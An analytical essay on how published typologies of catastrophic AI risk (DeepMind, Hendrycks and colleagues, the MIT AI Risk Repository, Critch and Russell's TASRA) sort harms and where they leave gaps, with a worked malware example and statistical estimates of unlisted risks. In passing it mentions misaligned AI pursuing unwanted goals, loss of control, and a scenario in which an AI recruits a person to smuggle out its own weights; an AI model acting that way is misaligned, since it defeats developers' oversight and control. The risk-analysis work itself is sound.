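# Catastrophic AI risks missing from existing typologies, and how to find them

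## How catastrophic AI risks are sorted, and what counts as a gap

A typology of AI risk sorts the possible harms from artificial intelligence into named categories. Most typologies use some version of three categories. Misuse means that a person uses an AI system to cause harm. An accident is harm that nobody in charge of the system intended. Structural risk is harm that arises from incentives and interactions among many actors, rather than from any one person's malice or error. A typology of catastrophic risk sorts harms on the scale of a society or larger, though authors set different thresholds. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter (Grey and Segerie, 2025), reserves the word "catastrophic" for risks that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population.

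Whether a typology is complete depends a good deal on how it handles mixed cases, such as the following example, which will be useful throughout. An attacker who wants to damage a single company has an AI model write malware that copies itself from machine to machine, and he releases it on the company's network. The malware damages the company as he hoped, but it also spreads, perhaps through a supplier's connection, to computers outside the company, including some that belong to hospitals. Patient records and scheduling systems stop working, surgeons cancel operations, and ambulances have to go elsewhere. The attacker never meant to affect hospitals and gains nothing from it. The result is a local disaster if the malware reaches three hospitals and a catastrophe if it reaches most of a country's hospitals, and the attacker can't control which happens after he releases it.

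The damage to the company is plainly misuse, but the hospital shutdown is harder to classify. It could count as misuse because it resulted from the attacker using AI to cause harm, but it also fits the definition of an accident because nobody in charge of the system intended it. It could arguably be structural too, if the hospitals ran exposed machines because every hospital under the same budget pressure did. Some of this difficulty comes from a wider dispute over whether accidents and misuse can be cleanly separated. The rest depends on the particular typology and its purpose.

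### Four typologies and their purposes

In the late 2010s, most discussion of AI risk used only two categories, misuse and accident. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this split left out a great deal. They described misuse risk as the possibility that people use AI unethically, most clearly when their motives are malicious, and accident risk as harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. They pointed out that both categories focus on the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which covers how a technology changes the environment in which people make decisions and how that environment in turn shapes the technology.

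Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish misuse and accidents from structural risks by asking whether a change in one agent, such as a user with better motives or a more careful engineer, would have substantially reduced the chance of harm. If the risk would have stayed about the same, it is structural. They wrote for people who were then setting up AI policy initiatives, and they wanted those initiatives to bring in social scientists and historians and to spend more time on collective norms and institutions.

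They called structure a perspective, and did not mean it as a third category for leftover events. Their example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that braking off because they feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The engineers were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive. The crash was an accident with structural causes, and this approach allows both descriptions.

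Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, wrote for a general audience and organised their survey around sources of risk that call for intervention. They have four:

- **Malicious use:** people or groups intentionally use AI to cause widespread harm.
- **AI race:** competition pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems or to hand control over to them.
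- **Organisational risks:** accidents arise from the complexity of AI systems and of the organisations that develop them.
- **Rogue AIs:** people fail to control systems more intelligent than themselves.

They match these with four kinds of cause: intentional, environmental or structural, accidental, and internal. They also make proposals under each heading, such as restricted access to dangerous models and legal liability for developers under malicious use, and audits and better information security under organisational risks.

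The typology in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) has a narrower purpose. It is part of Google DeepMind's research plan for artificial general intelligence, defined as a system that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The plan concerns "severe harm", meaning harm consequential enough to hurt humanity significantly, though Shah and colleagues leave the exact threshold to society. They group pathways to harm by the kind of mitigation that would help, which leads them to ask which actor, if any, has bad intent. In misuse, the user intentionally has the system cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system produces a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm, without knowing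 that it would. Structural risks come from interactions between several people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented the harm.

These definitions use "knowingly" in an unusually wide sense. Shah and colleagues count an AI system as knowing something if the relevant factor is present in the system or its training process, so that one could in principle predict the harm from the system alone. They classify harm that depends on facts outside the system as a mistake. Their example is a normally funny joke about death, told to a user who is at a funeral and has not said so.

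The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is a synthesis of evidence for governments, with origins in the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom hosted in 2023. Its purpose is to help policymakers who must decide about new risks before the evidence on them is in. It has three headings. Misuse covers actors who deliberately use AI systems to cause harm. Malfunctions are cases in which AI systems fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways, and this heading includes loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks result from widespread deployment across society and the economy. (The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for large-scale harm from general-purpose models.)

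These headings differ more than their wording suggests. The table shows where three cases fall in each typology. The placements of the malware case, and of job loss in the DeepMind scheme, are inferred from the definitions.

| Case | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Hendrycks and colleagues | Shah and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system pursues a goal its developer did not want | Accident | Rogue AIs | Misalignment | Malfunctions |
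| Automation puts very many people out of work | Structural | AI race | Structural risks | Systemic risks |
| Malware aimed at one company shuts down hospitals | Misuse, with structural causes if many hospitals were exposed for the same reason | Malicious use | Misuse for the attack; the spread partly fits mistakes | Misuse, under cyberattacks |

The first row shows how much the meaning of "accident" has changed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use it for every case of an AI system behaving in unintended ways. Hendrycks and colleagues use it mainly for organisational failures and put uncontrolled systems under a separate heading. Someone who compares only the headings of two typologies could easily mistake a difference in naming for a gap.

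The malware fits misuse best in all four, but the DeepMind definitions are precise enough to show a difficulty with that classification. Shah and colleagues count harm as a mistake rather than misuse only if the user "did not ask for or intend the harmful consequences". The attacker asked for harm at the company but intended none at the hospitals, so a strict reader would have to split one event between misuse and mistakes. If the model could have predicted that self-copying code would spread beyond the company, then it "knew", in the wide sense, and the hospital shutdown begins to look like misalignment too. This is a very literal reading, and Shah and colleagues probably didn't intend it.

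The choice of heading matters for some defences, such as deterrence, but not for others. A developer who stops the model from writing the malware prevents both harms, however they are classified. Shah and colleagues observe that institutions hold back deliberate harm partly by making it impossible and partly by making it unattractive, for example through the threat of prison. That threat can influence the attacker's decision to target the company, but it does much less to prevent a hospital shutdown he never considered. Anyone who treats the shutdown as ordinary misuse will therefore tend to expect too much from deterrence.

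### Exhaustive and mutually exclusive

A typology is exhaustive if every possible risk falls under at least one of its categories, and mutually exclusive if no risk falls under more than one. Sorting birthdays by month meets both conditions, because every birthday falls in exactly one month.

None of the typologies above works like that. Shah and colleagues write that their list is not a categorisation, because its four areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". Bengio and colleagues attach the same caution to their three headings. Grey and Segerie sort risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, but they expect most real cases to combine several causes and offer the categories as an aid to explanation. They have no category for accidents, which they treat, along with competitive pressure and corporate indifference, as a "risk amplifier" that makes every other risk more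 likely and more severe. This fits the malware case fairly well, as misuse that an accident made worse, but it fits a plain error less well. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI system that runs a power grid and overloads a transmission line because it did not know that the line needed maintenance. That case involves no misuse to amplify and no conflicting goal.

A list meant to help someone choose mitigations can be useful even if its areas overlap and it leaves some risks out. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned AI system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. This scenario belongs to two areas, but the overlap does little harm because the developer can apply the defences from both, such as tight access controls against the outsider and monitoring of the model. Omissions can also be harmless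 if the developer could do nothing about the missing risk or someone else is already dealing with it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a combination of areas may need mitigations that a developer would not find by considering each area separately, and they leave that problem to future work.

Such a list causes problems when people use it for other purposes. An analyst who estimates a probability for each heading and adds them up will count the overlapping scenarios twice. If a company assigns each heading to a separate team, each team may leave a scenario that spans two headings to the other. A legislator who reads the list as complete may assume that a risk missing from it does not exist. Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this misreading by stating that their chapter is not an exhaustive survey, but people tend to repeat the headings without that caveat.

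Adding a category called "other" makes any typology exhaustive but no more informative. A typology therefore can't be judged only by whether every risk fits under a heading.

### Five kinds of gap

A more useful definition of a gap is any feature of a typology that keeps the people who rely on it from noticing a serious risk. At least five kinds of feature can do this.

The simplest kind of gap is a risk that fits no existing category. Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave an example from nuclear deterrence when misuse and accident were the only headings. A nuclear state feels secure if some of its weapons would survive a first strike. Better AI analysis of sensor data might let a rival track submarines and mobile missiles that used to be safe, and the fear of losing them would push even a defensively minded state to escalate early in a crisis. This scenario fits neither heading because nobody has misused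 an AI system and no AI system has malfunctioned. The fighting need not involve AI at all. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that how likely the scenario is remains an open question.

A risk may instead fall into a residual category, the "other" heading for risks that fit none of the named categories. Suppose a health ministry collects reports of computer failures on a form with three boxes, for attacks on the hospital, equipment faults and "other". The malware was an attack, but not on the hospital, so a clerk ticks "other", which also covers unrelated events such as power cuts. The ministry has recorded the event, but its figures for attacks and faults have not changed, so nobody who reads the totals will learn that stray malware is closing wards.

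Some risks fall across two categories but appear under only one. The malware is an example wherever authors put cyberattacks under misuse and don't mention there that an attack can spread too far. Hendrycks and colleagues place research in which scientists deliberately train an AI system to be dangerous, in order to learn what it could do, under organisational risks because the feared outcome is an accident. That is reasonable, but a reader interested in the deliberate creation of dangerous systems would look first under malicious use. Bengio and colleagues make the opposite choice with manipulation, which they put under malicious use although their section also covers unplanned harm, such as the psychological dependence that some companion chatbots encourage. Both groups know about the overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues even have a short section on how their four sources of risk combine,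 in which a race leads a company to cut back on security, a model leaks, and someone with bad intentions picks it up. Even so, a search by heading can miss these risks, as can any count or assignment of work based on headings.

A typology can also name a risk but exclude it from its scope. Shah and colleagues define four areas of risk, then develop a plan for only two, misuse and misalignment. They leave out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged deployment, should make severe harm from them much less likely. They leave out structural risks because these often need bespoke solutions, including norms and institutions that a developer cannot supply. These reasons are reasonable, but Shah and colleagues also identify two settings in which a mistake could plausibly do severe harm: military uses, where competition may force early deployment, and scientific research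 in which an AI system develops a dangerous technology without recognising the danger. The plan leaves out those settings too. Bengio and colleagues also narrowed their scope, to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, and so dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition had covered. They name these omissions in a footnote and point to other bodies that consider broader concerns, including a United Nations scientific panel. Whether such an exclusion leaves a gap depends on whether somebody else does the work, which readers can't tell from the typology.

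The last kind of gap is the hardest to notice, because the risk has a category that is in scope, or at least mentioned, but is too broad to show what it contains. The structural heading in the DeepMind plan covers companion chatbots that distract people from real relationships, a loss of the sense of achievement as AI takes over work, misinformation, stable dictatorship, the gradual loss of human control over politics and the economy, and the possibility that AI systems are conscious and that people will mistreat them. Most of these get a sentence. Shah and colleagues aim to group harms that share mitigations, but they concede that this category falls short because each risk in it often needs its own approach. The mistreatment of conscious AI systems may not even fit the definition of a structural risk, because a single company could prevent much of it by changing its conduct. The heading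 also doesn't separate risks that might well end in catastrophe, such as a gradual loss of control, from those that almost certainly would not, such as distracting chatbots.

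## Comparing published lists and estimating what all of them miss

One way to look for risks missing from a typology is to compare it with other typologies. The MIT AI Risk Repository allows this on a large scale. It is a public database of risks that researchers at MIT, the University of Queensland and elsewhere copied from existing typologies. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes how they built it and reports 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The repository covers AI risks of every severity, from plagiarism to pandemics, so only some of them are catastrophic.

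### Finding the documents

On 4 April 2024, Slattery and colleagues searched Scopus, a large index of academic papers, and seven preprint servers for work that mentioned artificial intelligence together with risk, harm or hazard and some kind of framework, taxonomy or review. Two reviewers screened the titles and abstracts with ASReview, a program that learns from each decision and moves the most promising records to the front of the queue. They planned to stop when they had met four conditions, including seeing 50 irrelevant records in a row and finding four papers they already knew to be important. They found three of those papers, but the fourth was still several thousand records away, which they attributed to a bug. After they switched to a different model, each reviewer found it within two records.

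The repository began with 43 typologies, selected from 17,288 records after 7,945 were screened and 91 were read in full. The database search supplied 21 of the 43, citations led to 13, and experts suggested nine, so a keyword search alone would have missed more than half. By December 2025, recommendations from experts, authors and the public had brought in 122 more documents, of which 31 qualified.

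Slattery and colleagues included only documents that proposed a broad classification of AI risks that applied across places and industries. They excluded anything not in English, as well as book chapters, theses and commentaries. After registering their plan for the review, they also decided to exclude documents about a single category of risk. That rule suits a comparison of broad typologies, but it makes gaps in them harder to find. Somebody who notices a risk that everyone else has overlooked will probably write about that one risk first, and it may take years to reach a general list.

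### Two ways of sorting the risks

Slattery and colleagues sorted the risks under two schemes. For each, they started from an existing typology, tried to place a sample of risks in it, changed the categories where the risks didn't fit, and repeated this with more risks.

Their Causal Taxonomy has three variables. Entity records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk. Intent records whether the harm is an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal. Timing records whether the risk occurs before or after deployment. Each variable also has a third level, "Other". The Domain Taxonomy sorts by the kind of hazard or harm. It has seven domains:

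- unfair treatment of groups and toxic content
- breaches of privacy or security
- misinformation
- deliberate misuse by people who want to cause harm
- problems in how people relate to AI, such as over-reliance
- damage to society, the economy or the environment
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

These divide into 24 subdomains, such as "competitive dynamics" and "lack of capability or robustness".

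Slattery and colleagues revised the Domain Taxonomy until it fit the collected risks well, so that fit is not evidence that the scheme has room for a risk nobody has listed. About 219 of the 1,725 entries have no subdomain, because the source gave too little detail or the entry didn't meet the team's definition of a risk. Most of these entries are probably just vague, but anyone looking for gaps would want to read them.

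### How much each typology covers

On average, a document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, with a range from one to 20. When the repository first appeared in 2024, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, CSAIL, reported that even the most thorough framework left out about 30% of the risks. That figure matches *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, by Gabriel and colleagues, which covers 16 of the 23 subdomains the scheme had at the time. A document by Gipiškis and colleagues on standards for general-purpose AI now covers the most subdomains, with 20.

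Coverage varies a great deal from one subdomain to another, as this selection shows.

| Subdomain | Share of documents that mention it |
|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% |
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | 49% |
| Exposure to toxic content | 33% |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 26% |
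| Competitive dynamics | 21% |
| Multi-agent risks | 7% |
| AI welfare and rights | 3% |

The last two rows are the obvious candidates for gaps. Multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another, appear in five documents. The possible mistreatment of AI systems that can suffer appears in two.

A low count for a whole document is harder to interpret. Hendrycks and colleagues' survey covers only six subdomains, but it is about catastrophic risks, so it would be odd to fault it for omitting offensive language. An average of 8 subdomains out of 24 therefore overstates how much a specialised typology misses within its own subject. It may also understate the gaps, because a document gets credit for a subdomain if it mentions a single risk there. A typology that lists cyberattacks but omits engineered pandemics would still count as covering "cyberattacks, weapons and mass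 harm".

The number of mentions also doesn't measure importance. Competition between developers is one of the four main sources of catastrophe in Hendrycks and colleagues' typology, yet toxic content appears in more documents. The repository has no figures for likelihood or severity. In ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*, Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, said the team wanted to notice if everyone focused on one type of risk and overlooked others of similar importance. The counts can show where people focus, but not whether two risks are similarly important.

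Some subdomains are also so broad that they can hide an entire subject. One of the 74 documents, by Coghlan and Parker, describes how AI can harm nonhuman animals. The coders gave it a single subdomain, "environmental harm", which they define through examples such as the energy use of data centres and the carbon footprint of hardware. No subdomain is specific to animals. Someone who used the 24 subdomains as a checklist, as Slattery and colleagues recommend, could tick "environmental harm" after considering only energy use and never think about farm animals.

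### Mixed causes under a single label

The malware that is meant for one company but also shuts down hospitals fits poorly in the Causal Taxonomy. Coders give each risk exactly one level of intent, so they can't code the attack as "Intentional" and its unplanned spread as "Unintentional".

Their rules would put the malware under "Other", which they use both when a risk fits more than one level and when the source doesn't make the intent clear. The same category includes entries such as a remark that external tools create privacy problems for applications built on language models, so nobody could filter the database for harms that begin deliberately and end by accident. If a source listed the attack and the spread as two separate risks, the database would hold both but not link them. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the repository doesn't capture interactions between risks.

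An early draft of the scheme came a little closer. It had separate levels for "Both" and "Unclear", and its example of a risk with both internal and external causes was a chain with a deliberate first step: people program an AI system to seek independence, and it then starts to improve itself. The coders later wanted to separate ambiguous cases from risks caused by something other than a human or an AI system (one paper had mentioned aliens). In the next round they cut every variable to three levels for simplicity, and all of these cases went into "Other". Even the old "Both" level for intent wouldn't have isolated the malware, because it included risks that could happen either on purpose or by mistake, such as unfair bias, as well as those that involve both in sequence.

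Slattery and colleagues now code about a fifth of risks as having "Other" as their entity (21% in their main text and 20% in a supplementary table). "Other" covers both risks that arise from interaction between people and AI systems and risks whose cause isn't stated in the source, so the figure is only a rough upper limit on the share of risks that the coders recognised as interactional. In 2024 ITPro reported 51% for AI and 34% for humans, which leaves about 15% for "Other". The share has grown since then, but it's hard to know whether newer typologies describe more interactions or are just less clear about causes.

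The supplementary tables also cross entity with intent and timing. The next table adds up the percentages across the timing categories. Slattery and colleagues don't print values below 2%, so the sums are slightly too low.

| Entity | Intentional | Unintentional | Intent "Other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23% | 9% | 5% |
| AI | 8% | 20% | 12% |
| Other | 2% | 4% | 12% |

More than half of the risks with "Other" as their entity also have "Other" as their intent, so many of them are probably described vaguely, although a truly mixed case could also have "Other" for both.

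Slattery and colleagues report that 35% of risks are intentional, but this is not the share of misuse, because their definition of intent also applies to AI systems. Harm counts as intentional if an AI system causes it in pursuit of a goal its developer never wanted, although nobody in charge of the system intended the harm. In the table, only about 23% of the coded risks combine a human cause with intent.

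In a more detailed table, 75% of the risks under "cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm", the subdomain where the malware belongs, are coded as human and intentional. None seems to be coded as human and unintentional, which would describe the hospital shutdown. Either the 74 documents rarely mention attacks that escape the attackers' control, or they do mention them and the coders classified them by the first step. Somebody would have to reread the entries to find out which, because the totals fit both explanations.

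The Domain Taxonomy has a similar problem. Its categories may overlap in principle, but the coders put each risk in the single most relevant one. According to the supplementary notes, autonomous weapons may fail and cause harm that neither their developers nor their operators intended, but the coders put them under misuse because a person usually chooses to use the weapon. This rule is sensible for a database in which every entry needs one place, but a search of the accident-like subdomains would miss many of the cases in which a weapon fails.

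### Growth as a test of completeness

Researchers who analyse interviews or documents often stop collecting at saturation, the point when new material no longer produces new categories. The repository allows a rough test for saturation because its developers have released it in stages and numbered the documents in the order they added them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) gives the additions at each release.

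| Release | Documents | Risks | Subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | 777 | 23 |
| December 2024 | 56 | about 1,070 | 23 (inferred) |
| April 2025 | 65 | over 1,600 | 24 |
| December 2025 | 74 | 1,725 | 24 |

The rounded figures for additions add up to about 150 more than the final total. In August 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website listed the December 2025 release as the latest update to its repository.

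The number of risks more than doubled while the number of subdomains rose by one, which looks like saturation. It at least supports the conclusion that people who write general typologies of AI risk mostly return to the same subjects, and that 24 broad headings cover nearly everything they write. The emphasis has also been fairly stable. In 2024, MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy reported that about 40% of the documents referred to misinformation and 76% to AI system safety. The figures in the 2026 paper are 47% and 78%.

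Many risks could remain to be found without adding to the number of subdomains, because the 24 subdomains are so broad that most new risks will fit into one. For example, a new kind of weapon would belong under "cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm", as would malware that spreads to hospitals, even if no one had thought of it before.

The number of entries, by contrast, overstates the number of distinct risks. The researchers copied each document's categories as written and did not merge duplicates, so "privacy" can enter the database once for every typology that lists it. The total also depends on how finely each document divides its subject. The nine documents added in April 2025 contributed about 600 entries, or 67 each, while the nine added in December 2025 contributed about 200, or 22 each. The drop reflects the length of the lists more than the rate of discovery. A proper test would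 count distinct risks at some level between the 24 subdomains and the 1,725 entries, which would require someone to decide which entries describe the same risk.

Only one subdomain, multi-agent risks, appeared late. None of the first 56 documents has that code, but three of the next nine do. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond and colleagues, is one of the three. It covers no other subdomain, so a stricter application of the rule against single-category documents might have excluded it. The other two are broad typologies, so the subdomain would probably have appeared anyway, but with less evidence behind it.

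The earlier documents may have contained multi-agent risks under other names. If the coders didn't recheck those documents after creating the subdomain, what looks like a new risk may partly be an old one with a new label, and counting categories can't distinguish the two.

### Two estimates of what nobody has listed

Saturation shows whether discovery is slowing down, but not how many risks remain. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake, and one method they use is capture–recapture. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and later catch some more. If many of the fish in the second catch are marked, the lake can't hold many unmarked fish. Software engineers also use this method to estimate how many defects a group of code reviewers has missed.

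With risks, two authors' lists take the place of the two catches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one author lists 40 risks and another lists 30, and that 20 appear on both lists. The second author has found 20 of the first author's 40, which is half. If that author finds half of all risks, then the list of 30 must be half of the total:

40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the authors have listed 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different risks, so about 10 remain unseen.

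A second method works with many lists at once. It comes from the statistician Anne Chao and uses the rarest items. If many risks appear on only one list, it was partly luck that anyone found them, and there are probably others that nobody was lucky enough to find. If almost every risk appears on several lists, few are likely to be missing. Let f1 be the number of risks on exactly one list and f2 the number on exactly two. Chao's estimate of the total is

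seen + f1² / (2 · f2)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a set of lists contains 50 different risks, of which 12 appear once and 9 appear twice. The estimate is 50 + 144/18 = 58, so the lists miss at least about eight risks.

The formula gives a lower bound. Suppose the number of lists on which a risk appears follows a Poisson distribution, a common model for counts of independent events, with a mean λ that can vary from risk to risk. The expected number of risks on no list is then the sum of e^(−λ) over all risks. The expected values of f1 and 2 · f2 are the sums of λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the sum for f1 can't be larger than the product of the other two sums. The expected number of unseen risks is therefore at least f1² / (2 · f2) when f1 and f2 take their expected values. The two are equal if every risk is equally easy to find. If some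 risks are much more obscure than others, as they surely are, the true number is higher.

Both methods assume that the lists were compiled independently, but typology authors read one another's work and tend to borrow from it. Suppose the second author in the first example looked at the first author's list before finishing, so that 28 of the 30 risks are now on both lists. The formula then gives a total of 40 × 30 / 28, or about 43. The two lists contain 42 different risks, so only about one seems to be missing, although the actual number of risks hasn't changed. Copying also lowers Chao's estimate, because a risk that only one author found moves from f1 to f2 when a second author repeats it. If that happens to six of the 12 risks in the second example, f1 falls to 6, f2 rises to 15, and the estimate of unseen risks drops from eight to about one.

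There is good reason to expect this in the repository. Of its 74 documents, 27 set out to collect what other people had already written (20 narrative reviews or literature surveys and seven systematic reviews). Thirteen documents, some of which may also be reviews, entered the repository because they cited or were cited by a document already in it. Several typologies also come from the same people in successive years.

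Slattery and colleagues don't estimate the number of unseen risks, but their supplementary table of documents and subdomains is detailed enough to try the formulas on. It includes the 2024 and 2025 reports that preceded the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Each covers 11 subdomains, and they share ten. Capture–recapture therefore gives 11 × 11 / 10, or about 12 subdomains in all, but the real number is at least 24. The estimate is far too low because the two lists are in effect successive drafts of one project.

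The estimate can also be too high if two lists come from authors with different interests. Hendrycks and colleagues' survey of catastrophic risks covers six subdomains, and a typology of language-model risks that Weidinger and colleagues published in 2022 covers 13. They share three, so the estimated total is 6 × 13 / 3 = 26. That is close to the number of subdomains in the scheme, but the match is weak evidence for the estimate. The two documents cover different subjects, so they overlap less than two independent lists on the same subject would, which raises the estimate. Other pairs of documents would give quite different answers.

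Chao's method can use the whole table, and we can test it in a small way by following the order of the documents. After the first 56 documents, AI welfare had appeared in one and no subdomain had appeared in exactly two. The formula would divide by zero, but a common correction replaces f1² / (2 · f2) with f1 × (f1 − 1) / (2 · (f2 + 1)), which gives zero unseen subdomains. The next release added multi-agent risks. With all the documents in the table, no subdomain appears only once and one, AI welfare, appears twice, so the estimate is zero again. The earlier estimate was not strictly wrong, because Chao's figure is a lower bound, but it did not help show whether a category was missing. A single failure is weak evidence about the method in general.

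The estimate depends on how finely someone divides the risks, and risks, unlike fish, have no natural unit to count. If they are grouped into broad subdomains, most subdomains appear in several documents, so f1, the number that appear only once, is close to zero. If the raw entries are used instead and nobody merges duplicates, every entry appears exactly once and the uncorrected formula has no finite answer. Matching entries by their wording is also unreliable. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" can refer to a model leaking its training data or to citizens' freedom from government surveillance. Treating such entries as the same would make two rare risks look like one common one.

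Carefully matching risks across the lists could reduce these problems. According to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the database links each risk to its source, to supporting quotations and page numbers, and to the two taxonomies, which provides much of the material needed. Treating successive typologies by one team as a single list would also help, as would dropping reviews that only collect risks identified by others. Two people could match the entries separately and compare their estimates to see how much the results depend on judgement.

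Even that would leave out the risks that matter most for completeness, those that no author of a typology was in a position to notice. The documents come from a fairly narrow group. All are in English, all but five date from after 2020, and 36 of the 74 have a corresponding author in the United States or the United Kingdom. Adding more lists from the same group, or combining all the lists into one, won't reveal risks that all its members overlook. In the terms of Chao's formula, such a risk has a λ of zero. It adds nothing to f1 or f2, so the estimate is the same however many such risks exist.

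## Dividing risks by logic: decision trees and grids

An analyst can start from all possible risks and divide them with questions, instead of combining lists. Every risk then has a place, even if no one has thought of it yet.

A yes-or-no question divides cases into two groups with no gaps or overlap, because every case gets exactly one answer. For example, "Did a state build the AI system?" divides all AI disasters in two. Another question can divide either group in the same way. However many questions follow, each case ends up in exactly one of the final groups, or leaves. This only works if each question has a definite answer for every case that reaches it. If a state-owned company built the system, the analyst first has to decide whether the company counts as a state.

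### Critch and Russell's decision tree

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) uses a decision tree to classify societal-scale harms from AI. The principle comes from fault trees, which safety engineers use to check that they have covered every way a system can fail. A fault tree starts from the event engineers want to avoid, and each branch tests a condition, such as whether a subsystem is working. If the branches at each split cover every possibility, the leaves together cover every possibility too.

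Critch and Russell suppose that AI technology has harmed a society, then ask five questions about the technology's creators. For the first four, "no" leads to a type of risk and "yes" leads to the next question.

| Question | Answer | Type of risk | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a unified group, such as a company or a military, primarily accountable for creating the technology? | No | Diffusion of responsibility | Trading algorithms from many companies crash a market |
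| Do the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | No | Bigger than expected | A research system leaks from a laboratory |
| Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | No | Worse than expected | A popular product creates problems and partly solves them, but only for its users |
| Do they intend it to harm anyone? | No | Wilful indifference | A company accepts misinformation as a side effect of profit |
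| Are they mainly acting for a state? | No | Criminal weaponisation | Terrorists build an AI weapon |
| | Yes | State weaponisation | A government uses AI in a civil war |

The last four questions concern what the creators expect, what they intend and whom they act for, so they have no clear answer if no identifiable group created the technology. Critch and Russell describe their first type as a hedge against this problem. They give the real example of the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and the US stock market lost over a trillion dollars in minutes. They also describe a fictional "production web", in which companies automate their management and trade increasingly with each other. Eventually they use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need, although no one company is responsible.

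In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Yampolskiy (2015) sorted the ways an AI system can become dangerous into eight cells, by timing (before or after deployment) and by cause (a deliberate act, a mistake, the environment or the system's own changes to itself). A deliberate act after deployment might be a hacker reversing a sign in the system so that it tries to maximise cancer cases instead of curing cancer. An environmental cause might be a cosmic ray flipping a bit in the system's memory. Critch and Russell call the scheme useful but not exhaustive, because it relies on a system's creators sharing a single intention. There may be no such intention when several systems built for different purposes cause harm together.

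They are right about the scheme's structure, but Yampolskiy had noticed the risk. He wrote that groups of AI systems may become dangerous even if each is safe. He mentioned this under self-improving systems after deployment, where someone worried about stock-market crashes probably wouldn't look. He acknowledged that most of the problems he described could fit several categories, and he put each where he thought it most likely to occur. Slattery and colleagues later used his scheme as the starting point for the Causal Taxonomy in the MIT repository, partly because it was simple and widely cited.

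Critch and Russell argue that a taxonomy is useful only to the extent that it reveals new risks or recommends helpful interventions. Dividing risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number, they point out, covers every case but has no analytical benefit. They based their own taxonomy on accountability because it is closely tied to where new risks might emerge and which policies might work.

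It isn't clear how many new risks the tree revealed. When Critch (2023) announced the paper on the AI Alignment Forum, he wrote that many of its ideas would not be new to readers there. He hoped it would persuade people elsewhere that logically exhaustive arguments are a good way to identify risks.

### The malware in the tree

In this tree, the malware that an attacker wrote to attack one company, and that also shut down hospitals, has a unified creator, the attacker. He expected it to damage the company but not to have a major impact on society, so it belongs under "bigger than expected", with laboratory leaks and a surprisingly addictive open-source product. This path ends before the question about intent, so the classification doesn't show that he meant to cause harm.

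If the question about intent came first, the malware would end up under "criminal weaponisation", which would record the attack but not that it went further than the attacker wanted. Both versions of the tree are exhaustive and put the malware in exactly one leaf, but neither leaf shows that a deliberate attack had an unintended result.

The leaf also depends on who counts as the creator. If the technology is the AI model that wrote the malware, the creator is the company that developed the model. Suppose the company expected the model to change society but intended no harm. The case then falls under "wilful indifference" if the company foresaw a substantial risk, and under "worse than expected" if it did not. Critch and Russell don't fully settle how to treat people who repurpose someone else's technology. Under criminal weaponisation, they discuss delivery drones converted to carry explosives,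 but they list the unexpected repurposing of a research prototype under "bigger than expected".

One story in *TASRA* combines an accident with deliberate harm. A social media company trains a text generator to produce hate speech to test its filters. The text leaks by accident, and people who want to incite hatred reuse it as "scientifically proven insults". Critch and Russell put the story under "bigger than expected", although these people spread the insults on purpose. They seem less certain about Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which they suggest might fit "worse than expected" or perhaps criminal weaponisation.

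The tree loses distinctions between cases. If the technology has a unified creator, four questions remain, with 16 possible combinations of answers. Four of these are contradictory, because nobody can consistently expect a technology to have no major impact on society and also to pose a substantial risk to it. The tree sorts the other 12 into five leaves. The "Bigger than expected" leaf contains four of them, including two in which the creator intends harm. If analysts answered every question for every case, they could distinguish the malware from a laboratory leak, and the order of the questions wouldn't matter.

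The way a tree divides risks can also affect how people judge them. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, varied the structure of a fault tree for a car that fails to start. People were quite insensitive to what the tree left out, and they considered a branch more important when they saw it as two branches. Critch and Russell divide weaponisation into two leaves but keep all diffuse harm in one. If the finding about cars extends to AI, this might make weaponisation seem more important than it otherwise would.

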